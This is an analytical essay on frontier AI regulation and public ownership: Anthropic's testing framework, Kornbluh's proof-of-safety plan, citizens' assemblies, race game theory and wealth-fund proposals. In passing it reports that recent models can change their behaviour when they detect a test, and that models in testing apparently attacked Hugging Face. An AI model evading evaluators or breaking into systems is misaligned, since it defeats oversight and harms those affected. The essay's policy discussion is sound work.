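In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before an American airline can carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later if a fault appears. Amodei had previously supported mainly disclosure laws, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take and detailed rules might have missed them. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system, and Amodei concluded that it was time for binding rules.

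Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company published with his essay, gives the details. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. European law uses the same computing threshold. The spending test brings in companies that still have few customers, so a start-up with no sales and a research budget of $2 billion would have to comply. A university that trained an equally large model for $100 million would not.

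Developers would test their models for four risks: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, a report on the overall risk, including the risk from any substantially more dangerous models they use only internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review saying whether it agreed.

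Developers would normally hire their own evaluators, so they might look for lenient ones. Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. Amodei would also accept testing by a government agency.

A public agency could step in if a developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also step in if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. For example, if an evaluator found that a model could help a small group make a dangerous virus and that the developer's filters often failed to stop it, the agency could seek a fine or a ban on the developer's next release. In an extreme case, it could seek limits on the model already in use.

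Anthropic offers several ways to prevent favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The agency might have to ask a court for each penalty, and its emergency orders might lapse unless a judge upheld them. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It might also be allowed to act only on the specific failures and findings set out in the law, not on its own view of the risk.

That last limit would make the plan much weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. If the agency's scientists thought a model was deadly but the developer's evaluator disagreed, the agency could do nothing as long as the evaluator was qualified and had enough access. The FAA must also approve an aircraft before it can fly, whereas the framework asks for regular outside reviews instead of government approval before each model's release, so a developer could sell a model unless the agency found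 something wrong.

Aircraft are also easier to test than AI models. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that rules borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and medicine assume that people can specify the risks in advance. Engineers know that metal cracks and that engines suck in birds, so they can test for both, and an aircraft does not change its behavior during a test, as recent AI models can when they detect one. Anthropic expects the list of risks to change over time, but an agency can add a risk only after somebody has noticed it.

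### A critic's version

Karen Kornbluh, a former White House official, argues that AI companies answer to nobody. She would make developers prove that a model is safe, as drugmakers must for a new medicine. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) combines ideas from several bills and plans that American politicians put forward in the autumn.

A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government choose who tests a model before its developer releases it or uses it broadly in-house. The 737 MAX shows why that choice matters. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the plane's safety assessment, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The bill would cover powerful models that a company keeps for its staff, but perhaps not models still in testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face. A report that Governor Newsom commissioned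 goes further on this point by proposing that state-licensed auditors monitor the largest developers continuously.

Senator Mark Kelly wants technical and security agencies to define hazard levels for AI, and the safeguards each level requires, within six months. Biology laboratories already work this way. A laboratory needs sealed rooms and filtered air to handle a deadly airborne virus, but not to handle harmless yeast.

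Kornbluh does not trust agencies to do all this on their own, since companies can capture them and presidents can pressure them. The law would set firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying untreated waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by fixed dates. This gave companies, which usually gain from regulatory delay, a reason to want the standards finished. Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue to enforce the AI rules.

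Anthropic's plan and Kornbluh's differ most when the regulator does nothing. If there are too few testers to finish a review, Anthropic's plan leaves the model on the market, which risks neglect, while Kornbluh's keeps it off, which risks long delays.

Both Anthropic's plan and Kornbluh's depend heavily on the regulator's staffing. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. If the regulator stays its present size, Anthropic's plan would come close to self-regulation, while Kornbluh's could delay almost every new frontier model.

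### When the regulated company writes the draft

Anthropic sent its plan to Congress while preparing to sell shares, as Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Much of the plan nevertheless goes against the company's financial interest, which suggests that Anthropic wanted more than legal protection. Fines would rise with a developer's worldwide revenue and repeated violations. Congress would leave state laws alone unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and a developer that complied could still face lawsuits.

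Anthropic's interests are easier to see in the details. It recommends the disclosure duties outright but presents the power to block a model as a set of "possible approaches" for legislators to choose from. Its definition of a reportable incident closely follows California's, which might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face because nobody was hurt. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a broader bill in Congress that counts any loss of control of a frontier model, so it probably would have covered the break-in. The bill reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) notes that it also includes compulsory testing.

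OpenAI published its own plan eight days before Anthropic did. The outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and most of the institutions the plan relies on do not exist yet. The two companies disagreed about the most important power, the power to block a release, which makes it hard to argue that the industry is simply dictating its own law. Legislators can compare the drafts and ask each company why its rival was willing to accept more.

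A company's draft can still set the limits of what legislators consider. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies may have blocked the stricter bills, or legislators may have preferred rules that somebody had already tried. Either way, a law that copies what careful developers already do will mostly affect careless ones. This is useful, but it will not restrain a leading developer that wants to do something reckless and new.

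### What companies did when they asked the public

Neither testing plan settles how much danger people should have to accept for AI's benefits. That is a question of values, which testers have no special authority to answer. Companies have asked the public about values before, and Landemore reviews their attempts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. They trained a model on the answers, and in some areas it was less biased than a version trained on Anthropic's own principles. But a small internal team, advised by outside experts and by Claude, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. In 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they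 used AI and what they hoped to do with it.

In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach made possible. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, then compared their answers with its own rules. People agreed with the rules about 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content in response (LLMBase, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update*, 2025).

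Meta has held the largest discussions. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality. Its 2023 forum on AI chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. More than 1,000 people discussed AI agents in a 2024 forum. Participants gave their views before and after talking in small groups, so Meta could see how discussion changed those views. Meta says in general terms that the forums inform its product and policy decisions. A Meta employee told the online magazine Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to use what it heard.

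These exercises were all about how products should behave or what users wanted from them. None let the public decide whether or when a company should build a more powerful model, and the companies chose what to do with the answers. A random sample of 1,000 people is accurate to within about three percentage points, so the number of participants was not the main problem. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews are a less reliable guide to public opinion than such a sample would be, because they left out everyone who does not use Claude, and those people bear some of the risk without getting the benefits.

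A Taiwanese assembly had far more effect. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI to imitate real people. Tang recounts that officials chose 447 people who were representative of the population and seated them at tables of ten, where an idea could go forward only if the person proposing it persuaded the other nine. Tang reports that 85 per cent of the assembly agreed on the final package, that legislators from several parties backed it, and that the number of such advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

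Tang helped run the assembly, and comparing one year with the next cannot rule out other causes, such as scammers changing their methods. But the assembly is good evidence that ordinary people can agree quickly on a rule about AI when a legislature is ready to pass it, though a global assembly would have no legislature to do so.

### A global assembly and the stag hunt

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global assembly. Landemore and Tang returned to the idea in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published eleven days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. They argue that even chief executives who agree with him cannot stop the race, because companies compete inside a larger contest between Washington and Beijing, and each government fears that restraint would give the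 other an advantage. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

Landemore and Tang compare both contests to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. In AI, the stag is frontier development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

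To test the claim with numbers, suppose two countries each choose whether to race or to pace, where pacing means holding AI development to a safer speed. The table shows the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival will pace, pacing is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above two thirds. A country that is 80 per cent sure its rival will pace should pace too, and one that is only 50 per cent sure should race, although both would prefer that everyone paced.

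If racing against a rival who paces is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whether the rival paces (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Trusting the rival to pace no longer gives either side a reason to pace. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, but both end up worse off than if they had both paced.

Landemore and Tang's argument thus depends on how much a lead is worth. Its conclusion changes if a lead is worth more than 4, the value of pacing together. They think a lead is worth less than that, because unsafe AI might ruin the leader too. President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, implies a much higher value.

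Part of the disagreement is about how dangerous racing is. Suppose a safe victory is worth 5, a catastrophe is worth nothing, and the other outcomes keep their values. A president who sees a 10 per cent chance that racing ahead ends in catastrophe values the lead at 4.5 and will race whatever the rival does. A president who puts the chance at 25 per cent values the lead at 3.75 and will pace, but only if almost 90 per cent sure that the rival will too. Amodei estimates the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, so one person's range of estimates can include both games.

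Trust is also harder to build among many players. Suppose each of the five American frontier developers will hold back only if it expects the other four to do the same. If each of those four is 90 per cent likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all four will is about 66 per cent, just short of the two thirds needed in the first example.

Landemore and Tang want to build trust through verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could verify what a company is doing. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who apply the companies' own thresholds. Landemore and Tang think an assembly representing humanity, independent of both companies and governments, could be the witness.

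An assembly's members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would depend on experts for the facts. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that they would be better suited to setting limits in advance for officials who may have to act fast, and to judging afterwards whether those officials acted legitimately. An assembly might decide, for example, that no company may release a model with more than a certain chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Testers would estimate that chance, and a public agency would block the release of any model that exceeded the limit. A testing law would then reflect the public's judgment about acceptable risk, which Anthropic's and Kornbluh's plans lack.

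Another difficulty is that AI may be developing too rapidly for politics, as a Swiss citizens' assembly warned in a report that the technical university EPFL published in 2025. The assembly's 40 members had agreed on 20 proposals about AI. In an essay published a month before the one with Tang, Landemore suggested starting immediately with an online consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which each reach hundreds of millions of people. The consultation could produce a first draft of a global constitution for AI within months. Online discussions between people would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes how organisers were already setting up a global assembly in 2025, with climate as its first subject.

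The quick first step would have the companies collect and summarise opinions about themselves. Landemore cites a comparison of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and that the models tended to understate moral differences. Weinberg (2026), of Carnegie California, argues that democratic institutions cannot yet properly govern public deliberation that relies on AI. Landemore replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. But those corrections often took more than a century, and a decision about the pace of AI may be impossible to reverse.

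Landemore hopes for a global constitution for AI that, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, would have moral force but could not be enforced by any court. Such a public statement can be enough in a stag hunt, where everyone wants to limit their pace if the others will, because a shared limit lets them know what to expect of each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government gains by racing whatever the others do, so governments would publicly praise the assembly but keep racing.

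### The danger of state abuse

A government that can block an AI model can also use that power against its critics. It could hold back a model whose answers embarrass the president, or approve one from a loyal donor. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, an AI safety researcher warns that governments have often used real threats to take away freedom. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when it built the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed. The researcher argues that neither threat justified the loss of liberty.

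Austin points out that Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, also sits on the task force that manages the government's relations with them. Trump has threatened companies that slow down, so an agency under his control might press developers to release models sooner.

Anthropic's safeguards deal well with an unfair ban. If an agency blocked Claude because Amodei had criticised the president, Anthropic could show a judge that an equally capable rival had passed the same tests. The safeguards do less when an agency ignores a friend's dangerous model, because there may be no decision for a company to challenge. Kornbluh therefore wants citizens and states to be able to sue. Kornbluh would also give the agency its own source of money, so that politicians could not weaken it by cutting its budget. But the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads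 of most independent agencies at will, and neither plan can fully protect a regulator whose head fears dismissal.

A ban on releasing a model also leaves it with its maker, and perhaps with the army and the intelligence services. Strict rules could therefore limit the public to weak AI while the government and a few companies keep the strongest. Windows on Theory argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a careful company or a well-behaved AI.

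Amodei shares much of this worry and says neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to analyse it. He would also give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. These measures would address the danger more directly than any limit on a testing agency, but they need separate laws, and Congress could create the agency without passing them.

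### Slow rules and protected incumbents

Critics of drug regulation have complained since the 1960s of a "drug lag", in which patients suffer while regulators study a medicine that works. Amodei similarly complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process. If reviewing an AI model took even a tenth as long, several newer generations of models would appear before the review ended.

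Continuous auditing could remove most of the wait. A six-month review that starts only when a model is finished delays its release by six months, but one that starts four months earlier delays it by two. Kelly's deadline and Kornbluh's default rules would stop an agency from postponing its standards indefinitely.

The rules' content can also go out of date. Amodei draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy to warn that 95 per cent of compliance work could go to requirements that hardly matter, while serious dangers go unnoticed. He proposes limiting the law to four risks, so regulators would need far less knowledge than Hayek's planner. However, deadlines and audits cannot make an agency test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

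Compulsory testing could also protect the companies that already lead. Both of Anthropic's financial thresholds exempt small firms, but a newcomer that wants to reach the frontier will have to spend more than $1 billion a year and therefore comply. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but 5 per cent of a $1 billion research budget. A common fund for evaluators, which Anthropic suggests, could spread the cost more fairly.

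Neither plan deals well with models that anyone can download. A developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have, and users can remove the safeguards, so a test that takes safeguards into account will be much harder for these models to pass. It may be right to block the most dangerous ones, but downloadable models are also among the cheapest competitors of the leading American companies, and customers would probably pay more without them.

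### The race with China

Amodei gives one of the strongest reasons to fear losing the AI race. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a slowdown that let China take the lead could leave Americans unable to match its weapons.

Testing models before release need not slow research, however, because a developer can train its next model while testers examine the last one. The developer would lose sales and some of what it learns from customers during a two-month wait. China's small share of the world's leading AI computing power also gives American developers some room to wait, though nobody knows how long a lead based on chips will last.

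For anything slower, Amodei relies on a coalition of democracies. Its members would share advanced chips and chipmaking machines, deny both to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. In terms of the stag hunt, a chip shortage makes racing less rewarding for China. If the shortage cut the value of a lead from 5 to 3, a prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt again, in which trust matters.

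A chip ban can push China to slow AI development only if slowing down would end the ban. An unconditional ban instead gives China's leaders a good reason to build their own chips. Amodei would let countries join his coalition once they met its standards, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression, and the Chinese government is unlikely to agree to that. His coalition may therefore be better at keeping China behind than at persuading it to slow down. Landemore and Tang's proposal depends on Beijing believing in a shared slowdown, and a chip blockade makes that harder.

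Nobody can put the same pressure on the United States, whose companies and allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that his country opposes "anything to control" the technology. A Chinese leader who heard this and still thought the United States had a 50% chance of pacing would do better to race, even with the payoffs that favour Landemore and Tang's argument.

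## Proposals for public ownership and shared returns

Proposals for public ownership and shared returns address who owns AI companies and who receives their profits, which a regulator does not change by blocking a dangerous model. Some would have governments build AI systems themselves. Others would leave development to private companies but give the public a share in them, or tax their profits and pay the money out.

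### Public models and computing power

In September 2025 two Swiss federal technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model funded by Swiss taxpayers. They also published the code and documented the training data, so outsiders can check how they made it. Anyone can download the model, so people outside Switzerland can also benefit from it, as can companies that build products on it.

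Apertus is far from the frontier. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so this version needed about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about 80 times as many. A hospital can inspect Apertus and keep using it whatever an American company decides, but the model gives Swiss voters no say over what frontier developers build.

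American plans mostly offer researchers computing power instead of a finished model. The National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that began as a pilot in January 2024, gives academics access to chips, data and models, some of which companies donate. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest that much about every 32 hours in 2026. California's SB 53 only sets up a group to design a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, and that part of the law won't take effect until legislators fund it.

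Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The fund is worth about $675 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every six days in the third quarter of 2026.

None of these budgets could pay for a competitor to the leading developers, but they could still do a lot for oversight, because studying how a model deceives its testers takes far fewer chips than training the model. The plans for compulsory testing all need skilled evaluators who are independent of the companies, and public computing is one way to train them.

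### A joint project for frontier training

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together. If computing needs keep growing at the recent pace, one training run in 2030 could take tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Reaching that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which Belfield expects only the richest companies and states could pay. He argues that a joint project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by big technology companies or a single country.

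The partners would agree on a pilot and invest more if it went well. They would then merge the remaining projects into the joint one, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Governments and companies would share the cost, and in return the partners would get access to advanced chips. The project has no automatic trigger, so governments would have to agree to start it.

The cost argument has weakened since Belfield wrote the paper in 2024, because private companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The case for a joint project therefore rests mainly on legitimacy and safety.

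The obvious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power even further. Researchers who think one developer is reckless can now leave for another, and customers can switch. Neither could do so once every project had merged, and a government that controlled the only frontier project could turn it against its opponents. Belfield proposes including allies so that no country runs the project alone. How well this would work depends on where the computers are. If they were all in the United States, a president could take over the project regardless of how the allies voted, but allies that hosted a third of the chips would be much harder to ignore.

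A joint project with computers in several countries would probably be safer than a national one, but it is less clear that it would be safer than several private developers under strict regulation. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries until last, so China might spend years watching its rivals pool their resources without any assurance about how they meant to use them.

### Taxes, basic income and capital accounts

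In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper on how to share AI's gains. It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would own shares in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the fund's initial money would come from.

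The paper also suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and perhaps automated labour, as Fortune (2026) reported. The reason is that governments rely heavily on taxing wages. American workers and their employers pay a combined 15.3 per cent of most wages towards Social Security and Medicare, which fund pensions and healthcare for older people. When a company replaces a clerk on $50,000 a year with software, those programmes lose $7,650 a year. The Next Web (2026) adds that some of OpenAI's proposed safety nets would start automatically. For example, a law might extend unemployment benefits whenever unemployment passed a set level, so that people who lost their jobs would not have to wait for Congress to act.

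Amodei would begin with measures that keep people in work, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He also suggests wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. If a designer on $70,000 a year had to accept $50,000, insurance that covered half the difference would pay $10,000 a year. He would move to long-term income support only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale. For that he suggests either capital accounts, which are investment accounts in people's own names, or a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax.

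People would own the investments in their capital accounts, whereas a government can stop paying a basic income. The accounts would therefore leave citizens less dependent on the state once they had lost their leverage as workers. But someone who sold their investments in a bad year would have nothing left to live on later. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, Trump administration officials have discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

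### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company. This would halve existing owners' stakes, so a founder with 10 per cent would be left with 5 per cent. Whenever the company issued more shares later, even to its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. The bill also covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robots. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off its AI business, and only that part would have to give shares to the fund.

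Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5 per cent of that each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each of 340 million people.

Those payments are far from certain. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms are not profitable. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. If they paid 1.5 per cent of their value, which is closer to what large American companies usually pay, each person would get about $310.

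The bill cites Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, so a family could not safely rely on it for rent. Sanders's office says that AI companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who relied on the payments would lose income.

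The bill would also give the public some control. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, would vote the fund's shares and choose directors, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. At Anthropic, the founders' share of the votes would drop from 50.1 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders. At OpenAI, the fund would apparently receive half of the special shares that let the nonprofit foundation appoint the directors, which could weaken an existing check.

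However, the commission probably could not order a general slowdown. The bill forbids it to use its votes to coordinate competing companies, and the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei wants would require such coordination.

Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. President Trump prefers voluntary stakes, but his administration had released no details by July 2026. That month Altman, who had offered 5 per cent of OpenAI, suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early.

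OpenAI's foundation values its 26 per cent of the company at close to $200 billion, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $38 billion. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of that annually could send every American about $4.50 a year.

Gardels quotes a larger proposal that Altman has made elsewhere, a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of the market value of companies above a certain size, paid in shares. If the companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund kept them all, it would own 1 − 0.975^*n* of each company after *n* years, or 22 per cent after ten years and just over half after 28. Altman's tax would eventually take as much as Sanders's bill, but investors would have decades to adjust.

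| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Undecided, but partly AI companies | Every citizen | A new law, with no set threshold |
| OpenAI's tax changes | Companies and people with large capital gains | The state, for social programmes | A new law |
| Altman's share tax | Companies above a set value | Every citizen, through a fund | Each year that a company is above that value |
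| Amodei's job measures | Taxpayers | Workers who take a pay cut; employers who avoid layoffs | A lost job or a threatened layoff |
| Amodei's basic income or capital accounts | AI companies or people with capital gains | A large part of the workforce | A large, lasting fall in demand for labour |
| Sanders's bill | Existing shareholders | Everyone in the country | AI sales above $200 million a year |
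| Trump's voluntary stakes | Companies that agree to a deal | The government, perhaps the public | Separate negotiations |

### What a public stake could pay

Even a large stake in very valuable companies would give each person a modest income. Suppose AI and chip companies are worth the $30 trillion that Amodei imagines and a public fund owns 10 per cent of them, a stake worth $3 trillion. If the fund pays out 4 per cent a year, it distributes $120 billion annually, or about $350 for each of 340 million people.

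Owning the companies outright would raise the annual payment to about $3,500 per person. To give everyone $60,000 a year, roughly a full-time wage, the fund would need $20.4 trillion a year, 17 times what full ownership would pay. A 10 per cent stake could, however, replace a $60,000 wage for two million people. If AI displaced 15 million workers, as Goldman Sachs expects over a decade, replacing their wages would take a 75 per cent stake, which is more than Sanders wants.

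Taxes can raise more than a public fund because they reach the whole economy. A tax that brought in 10 per cent of America's $30 trillion output would pay for about $8,800 a person, and twice that if AI doubled output. The choice between a tax and a fund depends partly on who gets the gains from AI. If developers keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, as Andreessen believes, most of the gains will go to other businesses and their customers, and a fund that owns only AI companies will miss them. If developers keep a large share, owning them is much more worthwhile. OpenAI's fund would cover both cases to some extent, because it would also invest in companies that use AI.

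### Limiting the companies' power instead

All these funds and taxes would let AI companies grow rich first and compensate people later. The AI Now Institute wants to limit the companies' power from the start. It advises campaigners to begin with the ways AI already affects people's finances, such as employers using personal data to set wages and shops using it to set prices. It also recommends local campaigns against data centres. Such campaigns have led to pauses in construction in the Netherlands and Chile.

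Organised workers are central to its plan. In 2023, Hollywood's writers showed what a union can win when their 148-day strike led to a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The studios bore the cost of the agreement, and writers benefited without having to wait for mass unemployment to trigger it.

AI Now also wants governments to regulate the industry under a "zero-trust" agenda. Its 2023 framework of that name, published with two other groups, begins with strict enforcement of existing laws, including competition law. Regulators could, for example, stop Google and Amazon from being Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors all at once. A developer that did not depend on its rivals for money and computers would be freer to undercut them.

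Unions have to win such contracts while employers still need their members. Competition can bring down the price of AI, but it will not protect wages if every competitor automates the same jobs. It could also make AI development less safe, since more companies would have to agree to slow down before any of them could do so without losing ground. AI Now's approach is better suited to the next few years than to an economy that hardly needs workers, which would still need some form of shared ownership or tax.

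### When the government owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company makes money when the company grows. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that such a stake would give the government a financial incentive to help these companies grow. Under Sanders's bill, a safety rule that cut the companies' value by 10 per cent would cost the fund $700 billion. A politician who supported the rule might have to explain to voters why their payments had shrunk.

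Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would also have reasons to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere.

Governments already have some of this conflict of interest, because they tax profits. The federal government takes $21 of every $100 in corporate profits. A 5 per cent stake would also give it a claim to about $4 of the remaining $79, for a total of about $25, while a 50 per cent stake would bring the total to $60.50. A small stake therefore adds little to the incentive to regulate gently, and a 50 per cent stake nearly triples it, but only a large stake would pay people much.

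Norway has reduced the problem by separating the government's roles. The state owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor, and the safety regulator has been independent from the agency that manages the country's oil resources since 2004. Sanders's bill would similarly give the shares to a commission that does not regulate AI. But the president would appoint the commissioners and controls the federal agencies that might write the rules, so the separation could be weak.

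A fund with broader investments would have better incentives. If it owned shares in banks, hospitals and shops as well as AI companies, it would lose money when an AI-assisted attack shut them down, so it would have a reason to support rules that prevented such attacks. OpenAI's design has this advantage over Sanders's.

### Whether companies would keep their promises

OpenAI's proposals do not commit it to anything. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and a starting point for discussion. Tech Policy Press calls the paper a "policymercial", marketing in the form of policy. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington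 Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions government contracts and Trump's friendship as other possible motives for offering a stake.

Gardels shares the suspicion but thinks the paper deserves serious attention, because politicians have produced nothing as comprehensive. That is reasonable, since a good tax would work just as well if a self-interested company proposed it. The greater danger is that OpenAI will praise the idea of a tax and then lobby against any bill that would impose one.

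A gift of shares is harder to take back, but it can lose much of its value. If a company with 100 shares gave the public 5 and later issued 25 more to investors, the public's stake would fall from 5 per cent to 4. Sanders's bill prevents this by giving the fund new shares too, and a voluntary deal would need a similar clause. It would also have to specify whether the public's shares carry votes. Without votes, the public would receive some of the profits but gain no additional say over AI.

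Companies can make binding promises when they need something from a government. OpenAI accepted enforceable conditions from California because it wanted to restructure. The leading developers now want an antitrust exemption, and many in the industry want a single federal law. Congress could grant either in return for a permanent tax or a protected public stake, neither of which a company could later undo on its own.
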